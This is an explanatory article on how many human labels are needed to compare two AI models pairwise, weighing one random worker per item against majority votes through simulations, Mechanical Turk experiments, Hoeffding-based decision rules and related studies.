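# One worker per item or a majority vote: how many human labels it takes to compare two models

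## How two models are compared by asking people to choose

In a pairwise human evaluation, a person sees one output from each of two AI models, side by side, and picks the better one. After enough of these choices, the evaluator declares one model the winner. Developers use this method to judge qualities that automatic scores measure poorly, such as whether a sentence sounds natural or an answer is helpful. The website Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, also uses it to build public leaderboards from visitors' votes.

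An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 human choices can have one person judge each of 1,000 different pairs, or have five people judge each of 200 pairs and take the majority vote. The same person could also judge all 1,000 pairs. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues, 2021) compared such designs, first in simulation and then with paid workers. Assigning one random person to each pair gave a confident verdict at the lowest cost, although common advice in the field is to use at least two people per item.

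### From prompt to label

Psychologists call the task a two-alternative forced choice. *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study of realism in generated images, traces it back to Gustav Fechner's research on perception in the 1860s. Comparing avoids a weakness of scoring: two people may mean different things by "four out of five", and what one person means by it may change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured that drift on Arena. Between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the voting took place.

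A *request* is one pair of outputs, one from each model, and a *label* is one worker's choice between them. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues compared two small text generators trained on Yelp business reviews. They had each generator write 6,000 sentences with a set sentiment, verb tense and grammatical person. They then paired sentences that matched on those attributes and were similar in length, so that workers would not choose based on a preference for short or long sentences. After removing duplicates and shuffling the order within each pair, they posted 500 pairs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers read a definition of naturalness (could a native speaker have produced this text?), read the two sentences and clicked on the more natural one. Each task took about eight seconds and paid two cents. Workers had to be in the United States or Britain, with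 at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%.

On Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, and the site picks two models and displays both answers. It reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. The votes that Chen and colleagues analysed came from a screen with four buttons: "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". Visitors chose "both are bad" in about 17% of the votes on unchanged pairs.

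A strict forced choice has no tie button. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026), which compared methods for redrawing a picture in another style, left out a "no preference" option so that participants could not give up early on a hard pair. Xu and colleagues kept a tie button because they reasoned that ties are the more faithful record when two images look alike, even though a tied trial gives no information about which model is ahead. Without a tie button, a worker who cannot tell the outputs apart has to guess, and such guesses pull the overall result towards an even split.

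### Four ways to assign the workers

| Design | Who labels a request | Labels per request |
|---|---|---|
| One random worker | A new randomly chosen worker each time | 1 |
| Majority vote | An odd number of workers; only the majority choice counts | 3, 5, 7 or more |
| Two workers plus tiebreak | Two workers, and a third only if they disagree | 2 or 3 |
| Fixed worker | The same person every time | 1 |

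Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues use the name "One Worker" for the design in which one randomly chosen worker judges each request, and "Max Three Workers" for the design in which two workers judge it, with a third if they disagree. Every design produces one final answer per request, A or B.

Two workers plus tiebreak always gives the same answer as a majority of three, because it skips the third label only when the first two agree, and a third vote could not overturn them. If each worker prefers A on some request with probability $p$, two of them disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half. The design therefore uses between 2 and 2.5 labels per request on average.

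Choosing a random worker for each request costs the same as using one fixed worker for all of them. But individual quirks tend to average out over the requests when the workers vary, whereas a fixed worker makes the verdict depend on one person's taste and care.

Majority votes are common. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), for example, had three annotators judge each pair of AI-generated interfaces and kept the majority's answer.

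### When a lead becomes a verdict

The *win rate* is the probability that a random worker prefers model A on a random request. The *margin* is the distance of the win rate from one half. A win rate of 0.6125 is a margin of 0.1125, and two equally good models have a margin of zero. (In Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, the symbol for the margin is δ, a letter that Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues use for something else, the accepted probability of a wrong verdict. Here δ always has the second meaning.)

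The evaluator estimates the win rate from the share of sampled labels that went to A, and that share varies from sample to sample. If the two models are exactly equal, A will still get 6 or more of 10 labels about 38% of the time, but 60 or more of 100 only about 3% of the time. A 60% share is therefore much stronger evidence that A is better when it comes from 100 labels than when it comes from 10.

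Real evaluations often find gaps too small to show which model is better. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), Sencar, Beka and colleagues had experts compare versions of a language model blind on 150 prompts. The version with additional training on preference data won 28.0% of the judgements and lost 20.9%. The p-value was 0.166, meaning that equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Large samples do not remove the problem when the models are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that deleting just two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes put a different model on top. The researchers searched for the votes with the most influence on the ranking, so losing votes at random would rarely have such an effect, but a first place that depends on two votes is still weak evidence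 that the model is better.

A decision rule fixes how large a lead has to be. Suppose there are $n$ final answers and a share $X$ of them favours model A. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues declare A better when

$$X - t > 0.5, \qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here δ is the *error tolerance*, and $1-\delta$ is the stated confidence. If $X$ is below one half, the same calculation applies with the models swapped. The allowance $t$ shrinks as the number of answers grows. With δ = 0.001, it is 0.186 at 100 answers and 0.059 at 1,000. A 60% share is 0.1 above one half, so it passes with 1,000 answers but not with 100.

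The allowance comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Under this inequality, the average of many independent observations, each within a fixed range, is rarely far from its expected value, and the probability of a deviation of a given size falls exponentially with the number of observations. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general formula, which depends on the width of each observation's range. A final answer coded as 1 for A and 0 for B has a range of width one, so the probability that the observed share exceeds the true share by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for $t$ gives the allowance in the rule.

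The rule limits the chance of a wrong verdict. Suppose A is no better than B, so A's true share of final answers is at most one half. The rule declares A the winner only if the observed share exceeds the true share by more than $t$, which happens with probability at most δ. If the models are equal, a verdict for either one is wrong, and the bound doubles to 2δ.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes very little about the data, so its bound is cautious. If two models are equally good, the probability that the first wins at least 60 of 100 comparisons is about 3%, but the inequality gives a bound of 13.5%. A sharper test could often reach a decision with fewer answers. The guarantee also applies only to a single check, on a sample whose size the evaluator chose in advance. Checking after every answer, as Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues did, raises the probability of declaring a false winner by chance.

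### How many answers to plan for

The rule also yields a planning formula. If A's true win rate is one half plus the margin, the observed share will settle near that value. The rule then starts to pass roughly when $t$ has shrunk to the size of the margin. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2 \times \text{margin}^2}.$$

In the easiest comparison that Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues simulated, the average win rate was 0.6125. Suppose the error tolerance is 0.001. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.908, and the margin squared is 0.01266. Dividing 6.908 by twice 0.01266 gives about 273 labels, with one label per request.

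At 273 labels the expected share only just meets the threshold, so an evaluator who collects exactly that many has about an even chance of getting a verdict. A 90% chance requires about 490 labels, by a normal approximation. Lee instead uses a conventional test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, which requires roughly 2.63 divided by the margin squared, or 208 labels for the same win rate. The constants in the two formulas differ because the standards differ, but both formulas divide by the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed. Tightening the error tolerance has a smaller effect. Going from one error in a hundred to one in a thousand requires only 50% more labels.

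Small margins are common at the top of the rankings. According to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, two Google models led Arena's overall leaderboard in the week to 22 November 2026 with 1,527 and 1,520 points, a gap within the confidence interval. On the usual Elo scale, seven points correspond to a win rate of about 0.51. For a margin of 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the planning formula gives about 34,500 labels.

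A comparison that finds no winner is therefore weak evidence that the models are equal. Lee gives the example of a pilot in which 50 judgements suggest a win rate of 0.56. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 731 judgements, so a study that stopped at 500 and found no winner may have been too small.

### Requests are not labels

The $n$ in the decision rule is the number of final answers, one per request, but the evaluator pays workers for labels. *Labelling effort* is the total number of labels collected before a verdict, and Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues set out to minimise it.

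With one random worker per request, 273 requests use 273 labels. With a majority vote of five, the same 273 requests would use 1,365. A majority vote will often need fewer requests, because where most workers lean towards the same output, the majority picks that output more reliably than a single worker does, which widens the margin among final answers. But it can easily need fewer requests and still use more labels. To save labels in this example, a majority vote of three would have to finish in fewer than 91 requests, and a majority vote of five in fewer than 55.

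Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more ratings per item. In the experiments in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rankings were more stable with single ratings on a full set of documents than with double ratings on half as many. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports simulations based on seven datasets in which fewer items with more responses each worked better, in some cases with as many as 100 responses per item.

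Much depends on how far workers agree about individual requests. The usual measure is *Fleiss' kappa*. For each request, take every possible pair of workers who labelled it and count the fraction of pairs that gave the same answer; if three workers split two to one, that fraction is one third. Average this over all requests to get the observed agreement $P_o$. Then work out $P_e$, the agreement that would arise if workers answered at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is

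$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

so full agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. If the two answers are equally common overall, $P_e$ is one half, and pairs of workers who agree 80% of the time have a kappa of 0.6.

Kappa can be high when two models are tied and near zero when one is clearly ahead. If all workers agree on every request, but A wins half the requests and B the other half, kappa is 1 and the win rate is one half. A second label on any request would then add no information. If instead every request is alike and each worker has a 60% chance of preferring A, kappa is about zero, and taking the majority of three labels would raise A's share of final answers from 60% to about 65%.

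An evaluator who uses one random worker for each item cannot compute kappa, because no two people rate the same item. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports this problem in an attempt to compare groups of annotators on PRISM, a collection of human feedback on AI conversations in which each conversation had one participant. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues collected ten labels on each of their 500 pairs, so they could measure agreement. Kappa was 0.69 when one generator was plainly worse. For two generators closer in quality, it was 0.27 on one day and 0.38 when they repeated the same experiment on another.

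## The case for one random worker per request

The argument for using one random worker per request is that a second opinion on the same pair partly repeats the first, while a new pair adds evidence about outputs that nobody has judged. But a majority vote needs fewer pairs. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues counted labels to find out which effect is larger, and presented the results at the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference in June 2022.

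### Simulated workers

Each simulated worker has a *capability* $c$. A worker with capability 0 does not understand the task, and one with capability 1 is fluent and skilled. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues drew the capabilities of 100 workers evenly from the range 0.8 to 1, so all of them were competent. Each request has a difficulty $d$ between -1 and 1, where a positive number means that model A's output is the better one. The worker chooses A's output with probability

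$$P(A) = \frac{cd + 1}{2}.$$

If $d$ is 0, any worker picks A with probability 0.5. If $c$ and $d$ are both 1, the worker always picks A. A worker with capability $c = 0.9$ given a request of difficulty $d = 0.25$ picks A with probability 0.6125. On a request with $d = -0.2$, where model B has the better output, the same worker picks A with probability 0.41.

The difficulties came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.25, 0.125 or 0.0625. Model A was better in all three cases, with average win rates of about 0.61, 0.56 and 0.53. In each run, the program went through the requests one by one, assigned workers according to the design, and applied the decision rule after every final answer. It stopped when the rule passed at 0.999 confidence and noted how many labels it had used. The supply of requests, between 3,500 and 15,000, was large enough for every run to end in a verdict. These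 are the averages over 1,000 runs:

| Design | Mean difficulty 0.25 | Mean difficulty 0.125 | Mean difficulty 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random worker | 338 | 1,440 | 4,491 |
| Fixed worker | 344 | 1,454 | 4,526 |
| Two workers plus tiebreak | 461 | 2,011 | 6,729 |
| Majority vote of five | 722 | 3,141 | 10,850 |
| Majority vote of seven | 866 | 3,647 | 13,302 |

The majority votes saved requests but used more labels. In the easiest comparison, a majority of seven needed about 124 requests to produce a verdict, compared with 338 for one random worker. Each of those 124 requests used seven labels, so the majority of seven used about 2.6 times as many labels in total. A majority of five used 2.1 times as many labels as one random worker, and two workers plus tiebreak used 1.4 times as many. All three ratios were larger in the hardest comparison, where a majority of seven used three times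 as many.

The small difference between one random worker and a fixed worker is within the margin of error. The simulated workers have no personal tastes, and their capabilities are so similar that it hardly matters which worker labels a request. On a request of difficulty 0.25, the weakest worker picks A with probability 0.6 and the strongest with probability 0.625. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues also tried a wider range of capabilities and report similar trends, but they did not simulate workers who deliberately give wrong answers.

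The advantage of one random worker over a majority vote would be considerably smaller if the requests were more alike in difficulty. The paper gives the spread of the difficulties as 0.1, without saying whether that is the standard deviation or the variance. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.32. For the easiest comparison, the planning formula implies that a majority of five needs about 1.6 times as many labels as one random worker if the standard deviation is 0.1, and about twice as many if it is 0.32. The simulation's ratio of 2.1 fits 0.32 better. With that spread, the weaker model had the better output on about one request in five, and on those requests a majority vote makes an answer for the weaker model more likely.

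The averages are also higher than the formula predicts. With independent labels and a win rate of 0.6125, the formula gives 273 labels, and runs that check after every label should on average stop near that point or a little earlier. The simulated runs averaged 338. This may be because all 1,000 runs used the same requests. If the early requests happened to favour A less than the rest did, every run would have been slow. The 99% confidence interval for one random worker, 325 to 349, covers only variation in which workers were drawn and what they chose, so a fresh set of requests could move the average outside it.

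### Paid workers

For the experiment on Mechanical Turk, Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues trained three versions of a text generator called Control-Generate-Augment. They trained the full version on about 600,000 sentences, the second on about as many but with a simpler method, and the weakest on only about 1,300. Automatic classifiers found the requested sentiment in 99% of the sentences generated by the full version, 96% of those by the second and 66% of those by the weakest.

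The easy comparison was between the full version and the weakest one, and the hard comparison was between the full version and the second version. Each run, including the repeat of the hard comparison on another day, produced 5,000 labels and cost $100 in pay.

With ten labels for every pair, they could replay the evaluation under each design. To replay a majority of five, for example, they drew five of the ten labels at random for each pair and counted the majority's choice. They ran 100 replays per design. They left out the fixed-worker design because Mechanical Turk doesn't guarantee that the same person will label more than one pair.

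The table gives the average number of labels needed at 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 confidence. An asterisk means some replays ran out of pairs before reaching a verdict.

| Design | Easy comparison | Hard comparison, first run | Hard comparison, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random worker | 11 / 19 / 26 | 273* / 356* / 385* | 187 / 281 / 350* |
| Two workers plus tiebreak | 30 / 43 / 59 | 327 / 519 / 701 | 240 / 430 / 603 |
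| Majority vote of five | 50 / 70 / 95 | 452 / 671 / 1,010 | 357 / 668 / 987 |
| Majority vote of seven | 70 / 98 / 133 | 501 / 823 / 1,235 | 509 / 954 / 1,266 |

One random worker has the lowest average everywhere. At these pay rates, the saving is small in dollars but large in proportion. In the second run of the hard comparison, a verdict at 0.999 confidence cost $5.62 in worker pay with one random worker and $19.08 with a majority of seven. The difference between one random worker and two workers plus tiebreak was statistically significant except at 0.99 confidence in the hard comparison.

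In the easy comparison, the decision rule's minimum number of answers determined how many requests the majority votes needed. Even if every final answer favours the same model, the rule requires at least 10 answers at 0.99 confidence, 14 at 0.999 and 19 at 0.9999. Majorities of five and seven needed exactly these numbers of requests. For example, 10 requests with five labels each took 50 labels, and 19 requests with seven each took 133. Their final answers already all favoured the same model, so extra votes could not improve them. One random worker per request occasionally favoured the weaker model and so needed a few more requests, but still used far fewer labels.

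### Undecided replays and reused pairs

With one random worker per request, a replay could use at most 500 labels, one for each pair. In the first run of the hard comparison, 95% of these replays reached a verdict at 0.99 confidence, 80% at 0.999 and 49% at 0.9999. In the second run, the shares were 100%, 100% and 96%. The other designs always reached a verdict because they could draw more labels from the same pairs.

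The averages with an asterisk are therefore too low. At 0.9999 confidence in the first run, just over half of the replays would have needed more than 500 labels, yet the average in the table is 385. Under the planning formula, going from 0.99 to 0.9999 confidence should roughly double the number of labels, because it doubles $\ln(1/\delta)$. The average for two workers plus tiebreak did roughly double, from 327 to 701. For one random worker, doubling 273 gives a more realistic estimate of about 546 labels. That is 22% fewer than the tiebreak design needs, compared with 45% fewer if we use the table's 385.

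These replays also suggest that the design works only when there are enough pairs. An evaluator who had only those 500 pairs and required 0.9999 confidence would have failed to reach a verdict about half the time with single labels. Taking the majority of five labels per pair would have produced a verdict after about 1,010 labels. Text generators can usually produce more sentences easily, but new pairs are not always so easy to get.

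All 100 replays used the same 500 pairs and the same ten labels per pair, so the confidence intervals are narrower than they would be for 100 separate evaluations. With a majority of seven, any two replays shared at least four of the seven labels on each pair. In the easy comparison, some intervals have zero width. The average for a majority of seven at 0.99 confidence, for example, is 70, with an interval from 70 to 70.

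Repeating the hard comparison on another day gives a better idea of the uncertainty. At 0.999 confidence, the average number of labels needed with one random worker fell from 356 to 281. The 99% intervals for the two days, 326 to 380 and 259 to 303, do not overlap. The designs ranked in the same order on both days, which supports that ranking better than the narrow intervals do. But both days used the same two generators and the same question about naturalness, so the results are weak evidence about other models or qualities.

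### What the tiebreak design really costs

The average of 30 labels for two workers plus tiebreak in the easy comparison looks wrong. It equals three labels for each of 10 requests, and its confidence interval runs from 30 to 30. But the design uses a third label only when the first two workers disagree, which they seldom did in the easy comparison. A total of exactly 30 in every replay makes sense only if each request counted as three labels, even without a tiebreak. The paper does not explain how labels were counted for this design.

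Kappa allows a rough correction. If chance agreement is one half, two workers disagree on a share $(1-\kappa)/2$ of the requests. That is about 16% in the easy comparison, where kappa was 0.69. In the two runs of the hard comparison, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.38, it is about 37% and 31%. The design should then use between 2.2 and 2.4 labels per request. If the published averages all assume three labels, the corrected figures for 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 confidence are these:

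| Comparison | Tiebreak design, published | Tiebreak design, corrected estimate | One random worker, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 / 43 / 59 | 22 / 31 / 42 | 11 / 19 / 26 |
| Hard, first run | 327 / 519 / 701 | 258 / 409 / 553 | 273* / 356* / 385* |
| Hard, second run | 240 / 430 / 603 | 185 / 331 / 464 | 187 / 281 / 350* |

One random worker stays well ahead in the easy comparison. In the second run of the hard comparison, the two designs are level at 0.99 confidence, and one random worker leads by about 15% at 0.999 and 25% at 0.9999.

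In the first run, the one-random-worker design probably doesn't need fewer labels than the tiebreak design. Undecided replays made its published figures too low. Scaling up from 273 labels with the planning formula gives about 410 at 0.999 confidence and 546 at 0.9999, compared with corrected estimates of 409 and 553 for the tiebreak design. Both sets of numbers are approximate, but they give no reason to prefer either design on the number of labels needed.

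The simulation is less sensitive to this problem. Counting three labels for every request here too would lower the tiebreak design's average in the easiest comparison from 461 to about 375, still above the 338 for one random worker. The same holds at the other two levels of difficulty.

Larger majority votes could save labels in a similar way. The result of a five-worker vote is certain as soon as three workers agree, so the evaluator could cancel the remaining votes. In the easiest simulated comparison, this would reduce the number of labels from 722 to just under 600. The advantage of one random worker over votes of five or seven is therefore much more secure than its advantage over two workers plus tiebreak.

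### Other studies with a fixed budget

Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*. They were building GENIE, a system that hires crowdworkers to score text generators for public leaderboards, and had to decide how many people should judge each output. They tested this on 360 answers by the language model T5-11B to elementary-school science questions. Three workers rated each answer, and the researchers repeated the exercise on three different weekdays.

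They then compared two ways of using 360 labels, either a single label on each of the 360 answers or all three labels on a random third of the answers. They simulated each policy 500 times and measured how much the model's overall score varied. They tested yes-or-no ratings and a five-point scale, and combined multiple labels both by averaging and by majority vote. The score varied less with single labels in every set-up. The choice between single and triple labels mattered more than the rating scale or the way of combining labels.

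The test probably exaggerates the benefit of single labels. As Khashabi and colleagues describe it, the single-label policy covered all 360 answers in every round, while the triple-label policy covered a different 120 each time, so only the triple-label scores could vary with the choice of answers. If both policies had used new questions in every round, single labels should still have given a steadier average, but by a smaller margin. The workers also rated one answer at a time, so the study measured how stable a score was, not how many labels it takes to pick a winner between two models.

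Khashabi and colleagues chose to collect one label per output for their leaderboards. For short tasks such as translating a sentence, they collected labels on 800 outputs per submitted model, which cost about $600. For longer tasks, they used 300 outputs, which cost about $350.

For professional raters too, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* recommends one rater per item when the budget is fixed. The study used nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators, who marked the errors in machine translations from English into German and Chinese. The measure of each design was how often a repeat of the evaluation would agree with every significant difference found the first time.

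The translators' ratings also suggest why single labels can be enough. The researchers measured how similarly two raters ranked the translation systems, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For Chinese, the average was 0.29 when the rankings came from a single document and 0.85 when they came from all the documents both raters had rated. The raters often disagreed about individual documents but largely agreed about which systems were better overall, and comparing systems requires only that overall agreement. The researchers caution that the best number of raters may differ in other settings, because it depends on whether raters or items contribute more noise.

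The best number of workers per item can also depend on what the evaluator calculates from the labels. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* found that more responses per item worked better when the researchers measured the average distance between a model's outputs and human ratings. When they counted wins, more items with fewer responses gave the clearer result. A pairwise evaluation also counts wins, so this finding favours one random worker. It applies only loosely, though, because the models in that study won by coming closer to existing human judgements, not by being preferred by a worker who compared two outputs.

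*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It simulated evaluations in which raters carry their personal habits from one item to the next. Accounting for these habits raised both the total budget and the best number of raters per item. On one dataset, the best number rose from 40 to 100 with average distance as the measure. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues' simulation leaves out these habits, which real workers have. If a few people supply most of the labels, a large number of labels may contain only a few independent opinions.

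Some recent methods assume that the next judgement should go to a new item. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the best of many models on a limited budget. The method uses the current ranking to choose which model to evaluate next, then gives that model an item it has not yet had. Models near the top get more evaluations than weak ones. This helps when an evaluator has more than two candidates, but the researchers did not test whether a second judgement on an old item would sometimes be more useful.

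### Many workers at once

Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues prefer one random worker per request to a fixed worker because different workers can label at the same time. The two designs used about the same number of labels in the simulation. In the hardest simulated comparison, the fixed worker needed 4,526 labels and the random workers needed 4,491. The researchers estimated an average of eight seconds per label for their own task. At that rate, the fixed worker would need about ten hours, while a hundred random workers could finish in about six minutes.

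Speed is a weaker argument against majority votes. Five people can label the same request at the same time, so a majority of five takes more paid work but not necessarily more time. Two workers plus tiebreak is slower, since the third worker cannot start until the first two have disagreed. An evaluator who wants to stop as early as possible cannot make full use of a large crowd, because if 100 workers are busy when the decision rule passes, the evaluator has to pay for their labels too.

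Crowdsourcing sites do not automatically spread work evenly. By default, Mechanical Turk does not limit how much one person may do, so fast workers can take a large share. A handful of people can then decide the result, much as in the fixed-worker design, even if the evaluation was meant to use one random worker per request. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* recommends giving every rater an equal share.

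Khashabi and colleagues met a more serious version of this problem, in which some workers answered correctly at first and then began to answer arbitrarily. These workers were few but could complete up to half of the tasks. Evaluators who collect several labels per item can find such workers by looking for people who often disagree with the others, but single labels don't allow that comparison. Khashabi and colleagues therefore turned 10% of the items into test questions with known answers. When they used the system to judge German-to-English translations, they identified and removed five of 88 workers.

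Test questions increase the number of labels needed. If one label in ten goes to a test, a verdict that needs 338 useful labels requires about 376 in total. Test questions also work best when each worker labels many items. In simulations, the screening method that GENIE uses caught all the bad workers who had answered at least 15 test questions, 77% of those who had answered 5 to 14, and only 15% of those who had answered fewer than five. If one task in ten is a test, a worker reaches the fifth test question after about 50 tasks. If 100 workers share 376 labels equally, each labels only three or four items, and most will never see a test question.

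## The case for a majority vote of several workers

A single label may come from a worker who misread a sentence or clicked the wrong button, and the evaluator cannot tell from the label alone. If three workers label the same request, two careful workers can outvote a careless one, which makes the final label more trustworthy. This matters most when people will use the labels individually, not just count them to pick the better model.

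### How much a vote improves an answer

Suppose a request has a right answer, and each worker finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. A majority of $m$ workers, where $m$ is odd, is right if at least $(m+1)/2$ of them are right. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways this can happen gives

$$P_m = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k} p^k (1-p)^{m-k},$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ workers are right. Take three workers who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784.

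| Accuracy of one worker | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.874 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.997 |

A majority vote removes a larger share of errors when workers are more accurate. At 90% accuracy, a vote of three cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. At 70%, it only cuts it from 30% to 21.6%, and reaching 95% accuracy takes 15 workers. Each further pair of votes helps less than the pair before, because two extra votes can change the result only if the earlier vote was decided by one vote. When workers are more likely to be wrong than right, voting makes the answer worse. These results are known as Condorcet's jury theorem, after the French mathematician who published them in 1785.

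Questions of taste have no answer key, so the "right" answer can only mean the one most workers would give if the evaluator could ask them all.

### Ten workers against the experts

The classic evidence for voting comes from tasks that do have an answer key. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) had Mechanical Turk workers repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. In one, textual entailment, a worker reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump", but not from a report that the government plans to raise oil prices.

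The researchers collected ten labels on each of 800 sentence pairs, for a total of $8. The majority answer, with ties broken at random, matched the expert answer on 89.7% of the pairs. Experts who labelled parts of the same collection agreed with each other on 91% of the pairs in one part and 96% in another, so the vote came close to expert level.

By the formula, a majority vote of ten independent workers who were each right 70% of the time would be about as accurate, at 90.1%. More accurate workers who shared some of their mistakes could produce the same result, so the match does not show that the real workers erred independently.

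On another task, workers chose the meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages. The vote differed from the expert answer only once, by nine to one, when the expert answer wrongly classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company. Workers had more trouble rating the emotions in news headlines. Matching one expert took four workers on average. Surprise took nine, and for fear ten were not enough.

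Overlapping labels also allow better rules than a simple majority. In *Collective Annotation of Linguistic Resources*, Endriss and Fernández reanalyzed the entailment labels, which came from 164 workers. One of their rules gives less weight to an answer that a worker overuses. If a worker says "yes" to 70% of the pairs and the whole group says "yes" to 50%, that worker's "yes" counts as 0.8 of a vote and their "no" as 1.2. This raised agreement with the experts from 89.7% to 91.5%.

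Another rule accepts the most lopsided votes first and then ignores any worker who contradicts more than 15 of the accepted answers. It reached 92.5% accuracy, with about 22 more correct pairs than the simple majority. Neither rule could change any answer with only one label per pair.

### Recommendations and common practice

Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues acknowledge that using one worker per request goes against van der Lee and colleagues (2019), whom they cite as recommending at least two annotators per task. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because van der Lee and colleagues recommend two or more annotators for qualitative analysis and generally prefer a large sample of ordinary readers to a small group of experts. Giving each request to a new random worker can also bring many readers into an evaluation.

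Three is the most common number of annotators per study. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, all of which used people to judge longer AI-generated texts. Among the papers that gave the number of annotators, 32% had three and 20% had two, though not every annotator necessarily judged every item. About 30% of the papers explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote.

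These choices seem to follow custom more than calculation. The median study had 170 items, and none of the papers used a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size.

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) took the majority vote of three annotators and reports moderate agreement among them, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.525. Annotators could also choose "tie", so all three could give different answers and leave no majority. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which developed an AI judge of speech, used three labels for most comparisons and excluded those without a strict majority. The researchers also collected 20 labels on each of 30 comparisons to check whether a larger group would agree with the majority of three.

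In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) had three people score each AI-written story and averaged the scores. In a separate test of which story people preferred, they had one person judge each pair of stories.

### When each answer has to be right

Evaluators often reuse human labels as test sets for AI judges, which are models that assess other models' outputs. Errors in those labels make good judges look worse. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, annotators agreed on only 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one of them had labelled. Two independent workers who are each right 71% of the time on a two-choice question would agree about that often.

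If labels from such workers served as the answer key, a perfect AI judge would score 71% against single labels and 80% against majorities of three. A judge that was really ten points more accurate than another would score about four points higher with single labels and six points higher with majorities. These figures are only a rough guide to *ReFigBench*, because its annotators could also declare a tie.

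Evaluators can also keep all the labels instead of taking a vote. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) used 120 pairs of answers that six people had labelled. The researchers left out one person who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves, then scored each AI judge against all 600 remaining labels, five per pair. A majority vote would have treated a three-to-two split the same as a unanimous answer.

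To fix a model's mistakes, a developer needs to know which outputs are wrong. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020) recommends having three annotators mark the factual mistakes in each text generated from data. Crowdworkers had to find at least 70% of the known mistakes in a sample text before they could start.

If three workers each independently find a given mistake 70% of the time, at least two of them will find it 78% of the time, and at least one will find it 97% of the time. A majority vote therefore misses many real mistakes that one worker noticed, and is more useful for removing false alarms.

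If an evaluator has run out of new requests, collecting more votes on the old ones may still produce a verdict, as it always did in the Mechanical Turk experiment. Suppose there are 200 requests, and each worker has a 60% chance of preferring model A on each one. At 0.999 confidence, the decision rule requires A to win just over 63% of the final answers. With single labels, A reaches that threshold about one time in six. With a majority of seven, A's expected share rises to 71%, and it reaches the threshold about 99% of the time.

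This is the best case for voting, because the same model is better on every request. It also takes 1,400 labels, so it makes sense only if more requests are unavailable or very expensive.

When several workers label the same items, their agreement can show whether they understand the task in the same way. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues took the kappa of 0.69 in their easy comparison as a sign that their workers did. Low agreement is harder to interpret because, as Mei and colleagues point out, it may mean that the instructions are unclear or that people have different tastes.

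The pattern of disagreement can help show its cause. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the disagreements were between one person who chose a tie and another who picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. An evaluator who saw this in a pilot could explain more clearly when to choose a tie, or remove the option. A pilot needs only a small batch of requests with several labels each, and the main evaluation can still use one worker per request.

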